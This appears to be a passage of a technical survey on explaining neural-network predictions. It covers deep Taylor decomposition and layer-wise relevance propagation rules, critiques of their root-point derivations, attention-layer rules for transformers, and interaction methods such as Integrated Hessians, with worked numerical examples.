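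A bias changes the amount to be divided but not the proportions. With b = −0.5, the activation falls to 0.5, and the scores under the first three rules fall by half. Gradient × input still gives 2 and −1, which no longer add up to the activation. A fourth rule, the z-rule, comes from moving towards the origin along v = x, and its shares are proportional to xᵢwᵢ. Its scores here are 1 and −0.5. It agrees with gradient × input only when the bias is zero.

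### What holds for one layer

Montavon and colleagues judge the resulting heatmap, an image that shows each pixel's score at its position, by two properties. They call a heatmap conservative if its scores always add up to f(x), positive if no score is ever below zero, and consistent if both hold. A consistent heatmap has to be blank when f(x) = 0, whereas one that is only conservative could contain positive and negative scores that cancel.

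They prove that all three rules give consistent heatmaps for the one-layer network if no bias is positive and the inputs lie in the range for which they designed the rule. The z^B-rule also requires l ≤ 0 ≤ h. The heatmaps are consistent because the shares are never negative and add up to 1. For the z^B-rule, the numerator equals (xᵢ − l)wᵢ⁺ + (xᵢ − h)wᵢ⁻. Both factors are non-negative in the first product and non-positive in the second, so neither product can be negative. If all the numerators are zero, the neuron is off and has no relevance to pass down.

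The condition on the biases ensures that the search finds a root within the allowed range. Under the z⁺-rule, the search ends where every input with a positive weight is zero. This leaves only the negative contributions and the bias, so the neuron can be active only if the bias is positive. If the neuron in the table had a bias of 2, its activation would be 3, and setting x₁ to zero would only reduce it to 1. The formula would place the root at x₁ = −0.5, but a ReLU unit's output cannot be negative.

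An equal split of the relevance among all pixels would also be consistent, so the theorem does not show that the relevance goes to the right pixels.

### Relevance models for deeper networks

In the one-layer network, the relevance of a hidden unit is its activation, which is a known function of the pixels. In a deeper network it also depends on the layers above, because a strongly active neuron may contribute little to the class being explained. Expanding the relevance over the layer below therefore requires a formula for it in terms of that layer. Montavon and colleagues call such a formula a relevance model and propose two.

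The first, the min-max model, is a small one-layer network trained to predict a neuron's relevance from the activations below it. Its biases depend on the relevance in the layer above and can never be positive, so they suppress a unit when no higher-level feature supports it. The model has the same form as the one-layer network, so the same rules apply. The scores are conservative up to the model's prediction error, but the method requires extra training for each network being explained.

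The second model needs no training. Suppose that the layer above has already passed down its relevance by the z⁺-rule. A neuron k with activation hₖ then has the relevance

Rₖ = hₖcₖ, where cₖ = Σₗ wₖₗ⁺Rₗ / Σₘ hₘwₘₗ⁺.

Here l runs over the neurons above and m over all the neurons in the same layer as k. If cₖ were a positive constant, Rₖ would be a ReLU neuron with the weights and bias of neuron k multiplied by cₖ. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) calls it a relevance neuron. The factor cₖ cancels from the shares, so the one-layer rules apply unchanged. The argument depends on the factor hₖ, which the z⁺-rule supplies but the w²-rule does not. The training-free model therefore uses the z⁺-rule in every layer except the first, where the w²-rule or the z^B-rule can replace it.

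But cₖ isn't constant, since it depends on the activations. Montavon and colleagues argue that the dependence is weak because hₖ is only one of many terms in the sum over m. For instance, suppose 100 neurons with activation 1 feed into a neuron with weights of 1 and a bias of −50. The upper neuron has an activation of 50 and passes 0.5 to each neuron below, so cₖ is 0.5. If neuron k's activation falls almost to 0 and the others stay the same, cₖ is still about 0.495. When the network pools several units into one, for example by taking their maximum, cₖ has an additional factor equal to the pooled value divided by the sum of the units. Rescaling the units or swapping their activations doesn't change this factor.

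The weak point of the argument is that neurons in the same layer share inputs, so their activations seldom change one at a time. Consider a network with non-negative inputs, hidden units h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and output max(0, h₁ − h₂), which always equals x₁. For the input (1, 2), the output is 1, and the z⁺-rule assigns all of it to h₁ because h₂ has a negative weight. It is then divided in proportion to the inputs of h₁, so x₁ receives 1/3 and x₂ receives 2/3. The heatmap is consistent, but most of the relevance goes to x₂, which has no effect on the output. The error comes from treating c as a constant 1/3, when it is actually x₁/(x₁ + x₂), which falls as x₂ rises and exactly offsets the increase in h₁.

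Sixt and Landgraf point out that c could be locally constant if the root stayed in the same linear region as the input, but the rules don't ensure that it does.

### The digit test and the ImageNet networks

Montavon and colleagues applied the rules to the one-layer network from the digit experiment. The w²-rule produced heatmaps similar to the nearest-root maps but blurred and not fully aligned with the digits. Blurring would be expected because the rule's shares depend only on the weights, so a hidden unit spreads its relevance over the same pixels for every image. The z^B-rule, with bounds of −0.5 and 1.5, also produced blurred heatmaps, but these were complete and well aligned with the digits.

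The two-layer network had a first layer of 400 detection units, whose outputs it summed in groups of four, and a second layer of 400 units. On this network, sensitivity analysis and the nearest-root map had assigned scores to the distractor. The deep Taylor heatmaps, which used the z⁺-rule in the top layer and the z^B-rule in the first, were less affected by the distractor and spread more evenly over the digit. The training-free scores added up exactly to the output, and the min-max scores nearly did.

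The exact totals confirm the algebra, but they are not evidence that the heatmaps are right, because the rules conserve relevance however they distribute it. The smaller amount of relevance on the distractor is better evidence, since the correct answer is known. The trained and training-free heatmaps were of similar quality, so Montavon and colleagues infer that treating cₖ as constant is acceptable in practice. The inference holds for this network, but the network is an easy test because it has only two layers of units with non-positive biases.

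The z⁺-rule worked on CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, which had been too large for the root search. It needs four operations per layer: multiply the activations by the positive weights, divide the relevance by the result, send the quotient back through the same weights, and multiply by the activations. This takes about as much computation as a gradient. The theory does not cover the normalization layers or positive biases in these networks. Montavon and colleagues skipped the normalization layers in the backward pass and treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that can absorb relevance. As a result, the pixel scores no longer account for the whole output. For the neuron with a bias of 2, x₁ would receive 1.5 and the bias would receive the other 1.5.

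On photographs from two public image collections, the deep Taylor heatmaps highlighted the dorsal fin of a shark, the head of a cat and both frogs in a picture of two. Sensitivity analysis gave one frog more weight than the other and missed part of the shark's outline. The deep Taylor heatmap was more diffuse for a flock of sheep against a background of similar color. GoogLeNet, the more accurate classifier, had sharper heatmaps. These are judgments by eye on a handful of pictures, and a heatmap that covers the object will look right even if the network relied on something else.

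### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The idea of passing relevance backwards is older than its derivation from Taylor series. Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in the same 2015 paper that proposed expanding a classifier at a root point. They defined LRP by requiring that the output neuron start with relevance f(x) and that every neuron pass down exactly as much relevance as it receives. Many rules satisfy these constraints. The first one they considered, the z-rule, divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. In a ReLU network without biases, applying the z-rule in every layer gives scores equal to gradient × input. Each neuron's relevance is then its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, and dividing the z-rule by the activation gives the chain rule.

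The z-rule is unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 10 and −9.99, each unit of relevance turns into scores of 1,000 and −999. Bach and colleagues proposed two remedies. The ε-rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator. The αβ-rule divides the positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢⱼ = (α zᵢⱼ⁺/Σₖzₖⱼ⁺ − β zᵢⱼ⁻/Σₖzₖⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0.

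The superscripts again denote the positive and negative parts. With α = 1 and β = 0, the second term disappears, leaving the z⁺-rule. Bach and colleagues had reached this setting heuristically, but it also follows from a first-order expansion if the activations are non-negative, the biases are not positive and cₖ is constant. Montavon and colleagues note in their tutorial that excitation backprop uses the same rule.

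Other popular settings of α and β do not follow from the three choices of root. With α = 2 and β = 1, the neuron in the table gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of −1, which match gradient × input only by coincidence. If the second weight were −0.25, the activation would be 1.5, and the αβ-rule would give 3 and −1.5, while gradient × input would give 2 and −0.5. Under the αβ-rule, the negative scores always add up to −β times the neuron's relevance, so x₂'s score changes from −1 to −1.5 even though x₂ inhibits the neuron less.

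The two approaches disagree about whether scores should ever be negative. Bach and colleagues gave an example of a rule that satisfies their constraints but assigns every input the same sign as the output, and they judged it unrealistic for many problems. The deep Taylor rules have this property by design, so no pixel can count as evidence against the object. The tutorial recommends these rules as the default, and recommends α = 2 with β = 1 in the hidden layers if one needs negative relevance or the heatmaps are too diffuse.

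Montavon and colleagues compared the two sets of rules on the same networks. The best LRP parameters differed between networks. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, but gave overly sparse heatmaps on GoogLeNet and a lot of negative relevance on the digits. The deep Taylor heatmaps varied less. But the LRP heatmaps were sharper and tended to put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, an advantage that Montavon and colleagues could not explain.

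Not every LRP rule conserves relevance, the constraint that gave the method its form. According to *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026), the ε-rule does not conserve it, and the αβ-rule does so only if α − β = 1. In the example neuron, ε = 0.25 gives scores of 1.6 and −0.8, so a fifth of the relevance is lost. The γ-rule does conserve relevance, according to the same paper. It multiplies the positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing, so it equals the z-rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows. At γ = 1, the example neuron has scores of 1.33 and −0.33.

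A more attractive property of the deep Taylor rules is that their scores change gradually with the input. The tutorial illustrates this with max(x₁, x₂) for non-negative inputs, written as the ReLU network

½max(0, x₁ − x₂) + ½max(0, x₂ − x₁) + ½max(0, x₁ + x₂).

Gradient × input assigns the whole output to x₁ at (3, 2.99) and to x₂ at (3, 3.01). The z⁺-rule gives about 1.5 to each input at both points. However, its scores depend on how one writes the function. The network x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁) computes the same maximum, but at (2, 3) its z⁺ scores are 2 and 1, while the first network's are 1 and 2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, warns that LRP gives equivalent networks the same scores only under standard rules and in certain architectures. It also notes that an input with no effect can receive relevance, as x₂ does in the network that always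 outputs x₁.

Practitioners now usually combine rules, applying different ones to different layers. The taxonomy describes this strategy, which gives attribution maps more faithful to the model's behaviour than those from any single rule. The w²-rule is still used for the first layer, for example in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which examines the image regions that game-playing agents rely on.

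Transformers need extra rules because their attention layers multiply activations by each other and apply a softmax. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes two solutions. One treats the attention weights and the normalization statistics as constants, much as Golden did for language models, and passes relevance only through the values that the attention weights multiply. The other, AttnLRP, also passes relevance through the softmax and the products that determine the attention weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) traces the AttnLRP rules to deep Taylor decomposition, with a first-order expansion of the softmax. Such an expansion is exact for a ReLU neuron up to the kink, but only approximate for the softmax, which is curved.

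## How the choice of root points decides the explanation

Deep Taylor decomposition derives its rules from particular roots, but Taylor's theorem gives no reason to prefer one root over another. SHAP rests on the Shapley value, the only way of dividing a joint payoff that satisfies four axioms. Sixt and Landgraf point out that deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable set of axioms. In their 2022 analysis, they worked out what the recursive expansion implies for any choice of roots.

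### Roots must stay in the input's linear region

A first-order expansion may be wrong outside the input's linear region. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working neuron by neuron does not free the roots from this region, even though a single neuron has only one kink. The region available to a root in any layer is never larger than the linear region of the network from that layer up to the output.

The method expands a neuron's relevance, not its activation, and the relevance depends on everything above the neuron. Suppose a hidden neuron h = max(0, x) feeds an output of max(0, h − 1), and the input is x = 3. The neuron switches off at x = 0, so the rules place its root there. But the output already reaches zero at x = 1, so the relevance has a kink there, and its slope is 0 at the root but 1 at the input. With a single input the score is the same, but with several inputs a wrong slope can change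 how the method divides the relevance among them.

Montavon and colleagues required biases of zero or below, which makes the output zero at the origin. Sixt and Landgraf object that the origin may still be useless as an expansion point. If every bias is −1, the gradient at the origin is also zero, and an expansion there gives every input a score of zero.

### Constant roots and moving roots

Suppose that the roots stay where they are when the input changes slightly. The first expansion gives neuron i the relevance ∂ᵢf · (aᵢ − ãᵢ), where aᵢ is its activation and ãᵢ is the root. To continue to the layer below, one has to differentiate this relevance. Both ∂ᵢf and ãᵢ are constant within the linear region, so the derivative with respect to aᵢ is just ∂ᵢf, and the root has disappeared. The same happens in every hidden layer, and by the chain rule the derivatives multiply to give the ordinary gradient.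 Only the root x̃ in the input layer remains:

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃),

where ⊙ multiplies matching components. If x̃ = 0 and the relevance there is zero, this is gradient × input. The formula assumes that all neurons in the first hidden layer share the root x̃.

Sixt and Landgraf consider one fixed root per linear region a sensible choice, partly because it would have to be found only once. But the method then returns the gradient, and deep Taylor decomposition was invented partly because gradients are noisy.

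The standard rules instead use roots that move with the input. The derivative of the relevance then includes the derivative of the root, and the theory places almost no restriction on how the root may move. For example, the network from the previous section has h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₂ and output max(0, h₁ − h₂), which always equals x₁. At the input (1, 2), the hidden activations are 3 and 2, and the output is 1. If we place the root of the output neuron at (r, r), with r = 2, the relevance of h₁ is h₁ − r = 1, and h₂ has none. The next expansion differentiates h₁ − r, so it depends on how r changes with the input.

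| How the root moves | Relevance of h₁ as a function of the inputs | Its root | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = h₂ | x₁ | (0, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| r = ⅔h₁ | (x₁ + x₂)/3 | (0, 0) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| r = h₁ − ½h₂ | x₂/2 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

In all three cases, r equals 2 at this input, the hidden relevances are the same, and the scores add up to 1. Because h₂ has no relevance at this input, we can place its expansion point right next to the input, so h₂ passes almost nothing down. All the roots lie on the edge of the input's linear region, as the neurons' roots normally do.

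With r = h₂, the root moves as the z⁺-rule prescribes, and x₁ correctly receives all the relevance. The choice r = ⅔h₁ gives the scores of the training-free method, because it makes the relevance of h₁ a constant multiple of its activation. The choice r = h₁ − ½h₂ assigns the whole output to an input that has no effect on it. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation. A derivation is poor evidence for a rule if it supports the opposite result equally well, though the rule may still work well for reasons unrelated to its derivation.

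With a smooth activation such as softplus, the expansion point could lie anywhere instead of being restricted to a linear region, although a good approximation might need many terms. A more serious difficulty is that the slope of a smooth function changes from point to point. The relevance in one layer contains a first derivative of the relevance above, so differentiating it to reach the next layer produces a second derivative, and the layer after that adds a third. A network with n layers therefore involves derivatives of order n. In a ReLU network, these extra terms are zero. For a softplus with β = 10, the fourth derivative at the bend is −125, which is 50 times the second derivative in magnitude. Sixt and Landgraf leave open how such derivatives behave in long chains.

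### A count on a random network

To test whether the usual rules keep their roots in the right region, Sixt and Landgraf built an untrained network with ten inputs, three layers of ten ReLU units, random weights and non-positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, they calculated the root points explicitly and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input.

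For the γ-rule with γ = 1, the gradients at the root and the input agreed for 38.7% of the roots, while the theory requires 100%. The other rules tested, including the w²-rule and the z⁺-rule, also fell short of 100%. Two points can have equal gradients without belonging to the same connected region, so at most 38.7% of the roots were in the same region as the input. In 13.85% of cases under the γ-rule, the network's output was exactly the same at the root as at the input, so the difference between the two points cannot explain the output.

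Sixt and Landgraf saw no need to train the network because one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They expect deeper networks, which can have far more linear regions, to do worse. Measurements by Szymkowiak and colleagues support this indirectly, since training greatly shortened the range over which image encoders followed their derivatives.

A root fails the test if the gradient differs at all, even if the effect on the scores would be negligible, so the count does not measure how wrong the heatmaps are. Montavon and colleagues claimed only that the factor cₖ, the ratio of a neuron's relevance to its activation, is approximately constant. A test of that claim would measure how much cₖ varies between the input and the root. Some of the tested points may also not be the roots from the original derivation, because in Sixt and Landgraf's pseudocode for their implementation,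 the distance to each root depends on the neuron's relevance instead of its activation. The two are equal for the output neuron but generally not in lower layers.

### Why some heatmaps ignore the upper layers

The analysis of roots followed a more practical finding. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) tested eight methods that replace the gradient with modified backward rules, including deep Taylor decomposition, LRP and excitation backprop. For all of them except DeepLIFT, the explanations did not depend on the parameters of the later layers. For certain LRP and deep Taylor rules, replacing the last layer's weights with random numbers did not change the heatmap.

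The cause is repeated averaging. Under the z⁺-rule, each neuron divides its relevance into non-negative shares that add up to 1. Suppose every layer has two neurons. In each layer, the first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% and 60%. The first neuron below then receives 70% of the relevance if it all starts in the first neuron, and 40% if it all starts in the second. The difference is 30 percentage points, and each further layer multiplies it by 0.3. After four layers, the figures are 57.5% and 56.7%, so it hardly matters where the relevance started.

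As the non-negative matrices of shares are multiplied together, their product approaches a matrix of rank 1, whose columns are all multiples of a single pattern. The upper layers can then affect only the overall strength of the heatmap. People usually rescale heatmaps before displaying them, which removes differences in strength, so the explanation for "cat" can look the same as the explanation for "dog".

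Negative shares can keep the difference from shrinking. If the first neuron passed shares of 2 and −1 and the second passed −1 and 2, the difference would triple at each layer. Deep Taylor heatmaps have no negative scores, which makes them consistent but also makes them lose information about the class. The loss is smaller if the neurons in a layer draw on separate parts of the image, because relevance then mixes less.

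Kohlbrenner and colleagues used this in 2020 in a mixed strategy for image classifiers, applying the z-rule, which allows negative shares, to the fully connected layers at the top and the z⁺-rule to the convolutional layers below. The heatmaps then changed with the class. Sixt and Landgraf accept this improvement but consider it incomplete. If the last convolutional layer divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid, the z-rule determines how much relevance each cell receives, but the pattern within the cells is still largely fixed. They also note that the tutorial by Montavon and colleagues had recommended using few fully connected layers so that the relevance stays connected to the predicted concept.

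### The CLEVR-XAI dispute

In 2022, Arras, Osman and Samek published CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark for explanation methods that uses computer-generated scenes of simple objects, questions about them, and masks marking the objects relevant to each question. The z⁺-rule, under the name LRP-α1β0, was particularly good at assigning relevance to the right objects. They suggested that the loss of information about the upper layers might dominate only in networks with very many layers.

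Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network of the same type, which reached 93.47% accuracy, compared with 93.3% in the original. For 1,000 cases, they compared the heatmap for the correct answer with the heatmaps for an incorrect answer of the same category and for a different question. Changing the question moved the relevance to other objects, but changing the answer made no visible difference.

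They attribute the contrast to the architecture. The network compares all 64 × 64 pairs of locations in an 8 × 8 grid and attaches a numerical summary of the question to every pair. The question therefore enters below the upper layers and affects the activations that the z⁺-rule uses to divide the relevance. Locations that match the question have stronger activations and receive more relevance, whichever answer is being explained.

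The benchmark result and the replication are compatible. CLEVR-XAI measures whether the relevance falls on the object in question, and a heatmap can do well on this test without depending on the answer. The rank-1 effect strengthens with depth, as Arras and colleagues supposed, but the replication found it in a network of ordinary size. One weakness of the comparison is that the evidence for "sphere" and for "cube" lies on the same object, so even a method that responds to the answer might highlight the same place for both answers. Such a method should still respond if someone changed the network to answer "sphere" instead of "cube", and Sixt and Landgraf argue that these heatmaps would not.

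### Judging the rules by tests

A defender of LRP can answer that the method never depended on Taylor series. Bach and colleagues proposed it as a set of constraints. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues first describe it as an algorithm, then show that it corresponds to a deep Taylor decomposition "in some cases". On this view, one should choose rules by how well they perform.

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) trained graph neural networks to detect patterns, such as a hub or a pathway, planted at known nodes of artificial biological networks. The models classified these patterns perfectly. The ε-rule and the γ-rule always ranked a correct node first and placed about 93% to 98% of the relevance on the correct nodes. The αβ-rule and the z⁺-rule ranked a correct node first only about 60% to 64% of the time and placed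 about 55% to 67% of the relevance on the correct nodes. They did worst on patterns spread over several nodes. All the rules had difficulty with another, sparse pattern, which the models recognized only about 80% of the time.

The z⁺-rule has the most complete Taylor derivation of the four, so the completeness of the derivation did not predict performance here. The same rule did well on CLEVR-XAI, however. The best choice seems to depend on the network and the task, and there is usually no known answer to check it against.

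Without such an answer, people may choose whichever rule gives the most plausible picture, but a heatmap chosen because it matches the user's expectations cannot then confirm them. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) calls α, β, γ and ε free "interpretability-hyperparameters", to be set or optimized. In their 2019 overview of LRP, Montavon and colleagues recommend asking the user what kind of explanation is most understandable. Sixt and Landgraf recommend using several methods and several measures of quality, and warn that evaluation is partly circular because judging an explanation requires knowing how the model works.

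### A derivation without root points

Montavon and colleagues left open how to derive the general αβ-rule, in which negative contributions also receive relevance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) derives it from game theory instead of Taylor series. Two players move through the network from the output to the inputs. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is decides whether to stop and, if not, which neuron to visit next. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. An input's score is the total weight of the paths that reach it on one player's turn minus the total weight of those that reach it on the other's.

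In one version of the game, the best strategies reproduce the gradient. In another, the players also receive a reward for spreading their choices, and a temperature τ sets the size of this reward. A player then chooses each input with a probability proportional to its contribution raised to the power 1/τ. If two positive contributions are 3 and 1, the probabilities are 75% and 25% at τ = 1, matching the z⁺-rule, and 90% and 10% at τ = 0.5. According to the theorem, this game reproduces the whole αβ family on ReLU networks at τ = 1.

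This closes the gap in the derivation and avoids the problem of choosing roots, but does not identify the best rule. Each permitted pair of α and β weights the paths differently, just as each search direction had its own root. The user still has to decide how much weight to give negative contributions.

The game does add evidence to the dispute over the upper layers. In the paper's experiment, randomizing a trained network's weights layer by layer could clearly change the probabilities of the backward paths even when the heatmaps looked alike. The backward calculation can therefore contain information about the upper layers that is lost when the paths are summed at each pixel.

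### Softmax, normalization and products in transformers

The problems with smooth functions also occur in transformers, because each layer contains operations that are not piecewise linear. A normalization layer subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. For the inputs (3, 1), the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the outputs are (1, −1). Doubling the inputs leaves these outputs unchanged, so the slope towards the origin is zero. The gradient × input scores for the first output are 0 and 0, although the output is 1. Holding the standard deviation at 1 makes the first output (x₁ − x₂)/2, and the scores become 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 1.

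The softmax in an attention layer turns a list of numbers xᵢ into attention weights sᵢ that add up to 1. Let Rᵢ be the relevance that arrives at weight sᵢ. If one expands the softmax to first order at the input, keeps each ratio Rᵢ/sᵢ constant and multiplies the derivatives by xᵢ, the relevance of xᵢ is

xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ).

Applying the softmax to the numbers 2 and 0 gives a first attention weight of 0.881. The first-order terms assign the first number a relevance of 0.210 and the second none, but setting both numbers to zero would reduce the weight by 0.381, to 0.5. For 6 and 0, the first number's relevance is only 0.015, while the reduction would be 0.498. The first-order terms nearly vanish when attention is concentrated on one place because the softmax is almost flat there.

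According to *Playing the network backward*, methods that treat attention weights and normalization statistics as constants include conservative propagation (Ali et al., 2022) and DAVE, a 2026 method for vision transformers. DAVE also averages the explanation over transformed copies of the image to remove the grid pattern caused by cutting the image into patches. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) does not treat the attention weights as constants.

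Fixing the attention weights makes the calculation stable, but it explains the output only for the attention pattern that occurred. A word that matters only because it directs attention to another word gets no credit within that layer. Even so, in the 2026 paper's test on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the game-based rule, which fixes the attention weights, scored 0.711 for how well the attribution is localized on the object, compared with 0.624 when ordinary gradients passed through the whole attention block. The comparison does not cover AttnLRP, which has its own rules for the block. A heatmap also scores higher on this measure for covering the object, even if the network used the background.

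Attention then multiplies the weights by values computed from each word or image patch. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the product is 2. Gradient × input assigns 2 to each factor, for a total of 4. A first-order expansion at zero assigns nothing to either, because the product is entirely a second-order term. Holding the attention weight fixed assigns all of the 2 to the value, and an equal split assigns 1 to each factor. These last two methods both conserve relevance, and the first-order terms give no reason to prefer one.

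## Second- and higher-order terms: how inputs act together

Representing products, such as an attention weight times a value, requires second-order terms, whose coefficients come from the Hessian. A diagonal entry, ∂ᵢ²f, measures how the slope in feature i changes with feature i itself, and an off-diagonal entry, ∂ᵢ∂ⱼf, measures how that slope changes with feature j. The off-diagonal entry is zero everywhere if the two features contribute to the output through separate additive terms.

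### Own terms and joint terms

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, use this difference to split the series. They take the derivatives at the input and write Δᵢ = x̃ᵢ − xᵢ for the step to the baseline:

f(x̃) − f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (∂ᵢf Δᵢ + ½ ∂ᵢ²f Δᵢ²) + Σ_{i<j} ∂ᵢ∂ⱼf ΔᵢΔⱼ.

The first sum contains each feature's own terms, and the second contains the joint terms. The same split works at any order. For example, a term in Δ₂³ belongs to x₂ alone, while a term in Δ₁Δ₂² is joint. Deng and colleagues require that a feature receive all of its own terms, and that each joint term be divided entirely among the features in it. These requirements do not fix the sizes of the shares, and attribution methods differ mainly in how they set them. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* uses the same split and extends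 the analysis from seven methods to fourteen.

For the running example f = 2x₁ + x₁x₂² at the input (1, 2), the split depends on the expansion point. The signs in the second row of the table are reversed so that both rows account for the same output of 6.

| Derivatives at | Own terms of x₁ | Own terms of x₂ | Joint terms | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 2) | 6 | 4 | −4 | 6 |

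When the function is expanded around the origin, the joint effect is positive because x₂ adds to the output only if x₁ is present. When it is expanded around the input, the joint effect is negative. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 6 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 4, but setting both to zero lowers it by only 6. The joint terms correct for counting the same 4 units twice. The sign of an interaction therefore means little until one knows where the derivatives were taken.

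Stopping at the Hessian can also misrepresent an interaction. At the origin, ∂₁∂₂f = 2x₂ = 0, so the Hessian does not show the interaction, which first appears at third order. At the input, the second-order joint term is −8, twice the full joint effect, and the third-order term cancels half of it.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, avoid truncation by averaging second derivatives along a line, as integrated gradients does with first derivatives. The score that integrated gradients gives to feature i is itself a function of the input, so one can apply integrated gradients to that score and ask how much each feature j contributed to it. For two different features, the result is

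Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)(xⱼ − x̃ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼf(x̃ + αβ(x − x̃)) dα dβ.

When i = j, the formula has an additional first-derivative term. All the entries sum to f(x) − f(x̃), and each row sums to the integrated-gradients score of its feature.

In the running example with a zero baseline, the first application gives x₁ the score 2x₁ + ⅓x₁x₂² and x₂ the score ⅔x₁x₂². The second application divides each of these functions in the same way. Integrated gradients allots a third of any multiple of x₁x₂² to x₁ and two thirds to x₂, so the values at (1, 2) are:

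| Score being explained | Part due to x₁ | Part due to x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of x₁ | 2 + 4/9 | 8/9 | 10/3 |
| Score of x₂ | 8/9 | 16/9 | 8/3 |

A diagonal entry is certain to be free of joint effects only if its feature interacts with no other. Janizek and colleagues are therefore too generous when they interpret the entry as the feature's main effect after subtracting its interactions with all other features. Here the diagonal gives x₂ a main effect of 16/9, even though changing x₂ alone from the baseline has no effect on the output. The joint term contributes 4 units, of which 20/9 are on the diagonal and 16/9 are off it. For a plain product x₁x₂, half is on the diagonal.

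The off-diagonal entries can still show interactions that single-feature scores don't. For example, the function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is on and 0 otherwise. With both features on, integrated gradients gives each a score of 0, the same as with both off. Integrated Hessians gives each feature ½ on the diagonal and −½ for each ordering of the pair, which shows that the interaction cancels the features' positive effects. When Janizek and colleagues trained a network on this function, its output was flat around all four inputs, so the Hessian at the input was zero and did not capture the interaction.

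For ReLU networks, the method replaces the activation with softplus because the second derivatives would otherwise be zero. Softplus is also smoother, which makes the integral easier to compute. For a single layer with d inputs, the number of points needed to compute the integral to a given error provably grows no faster than dβ². In practice, fewer than 300 points were enough, and about 50 often sufficed.

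To test the method against known answers, Janizek and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with five random features. The target was the sum of effects from all ten pairs of features, with coefficients from 1 to 10 in size. Each effect was a product in one dataset and a minimum or maximum in the other. They then scored each method by how well its ranking of the pairs matched the true ranking, with 1 for full agreement and 0 for none.

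| Method | Products, single inputs | Minimum/maximum, single inputs | Either dataset, averaged over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 | 1.000 |
| Shapley Interaction Index | 0.992 | 0.271 | 1.000 |
| Hessian at the input | 0.008 | −0.086 | 1.000 |

The Shapley Interaction Index, a method from game theory that scores pairs by masking sets of features, performed about as well as Integrated Hessians here. The plain Hessian's failure on single inputs is expected for products, because the mixed second derivative of 10x₁x₂ is 10 whether x₁x₂ is large or nearly zero. No method ranked the minimum and maximum effects well on single inputs, perhaps partly because the true ranking used each effect's whole value, some of which is due to one feature alone.

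In another test, the target was the sum of 20 pairwise effects among ten features. Janizek and colleagues multiplied these effects by random noise one after another, starting with the pair a method ranked highest, and retrained the network each time. A better ranking should make the error rise sooner. Integrated Hessians did best for all five kinds of effect, and the Shapley Interaction Index again matched it. Integrated Hessians is faster than the index when there are many features. For 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, they estimated the index would take about 1,000 hours, even with only 200 samples per estimate. With few features, Integrated Hessians was slower than the other methods.

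They also applied it to DistilBERT, a small language model they trained to classify film reviews. It rated "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network rated the sentence negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions, such as "movie" with "bad", were mostly negative. The three adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful movie" also interact positively, even though they don't make the review more favourable. The output is already close to its limit, so each further adjective lowers it less than it would alone.

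Janizek and colleagues trained a cancer-drug model on 12,362 measured responses to pairs of drugs, with 1,235 input features. The drug Venetoclax had the largest individual scores, but they varied widely between samples. Using Integrated Hessians, they traced part of this variation to a negative interaction with a second drug, Artemisinin, and separate data confirmed that interaction (p = 0.0002).

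### Averaging coefficients over a dataset

The last column of the ranking table shows that even the plain Hessian can identify the important pairs if one averages the size of its entries over many inputs. Particle physicists had already been using such averages. In 2018, Wunsch and colleagues proposed Taylor coefficient analysis for networks that separate the collisions of interest from background events. They compute the first- and second-order coefficients at each event and average their absolute values over all N events:

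⟨tᵢ⟩ = (1/N) Σₖ |∂ᵢf(x⁽ᵏ⁾)|,

and likewise for the second-order coefficients. The result describes what the classifier is sensitive to in general. It doesn't divide up any one output, since there is no baseline and no multiplication by a difference. The features also need a common scale, because measuring an energy in different units changes its coefficient.

A simple case shows why both orders matter. Suppose that two features usually have the same sign in signal events and opposite signs in background events, but that each feature alone has the same standard normal distribution in both classes. Neither feature alone separates the classes, but f = x₁x₂ does. Its slope in x₁ is x₂, which averages to zero, so averaging without absolute values would suggest that x₁ doesn't matter. The average of |x₂| is about 0.80, so with absolute values the first-order coefficients make both features look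 useful separately. The second-order coefficient for the pair, which is 1 at every event, shows that the classifier uses the relation between them.

### BiLRP: explaining similarity by pairs

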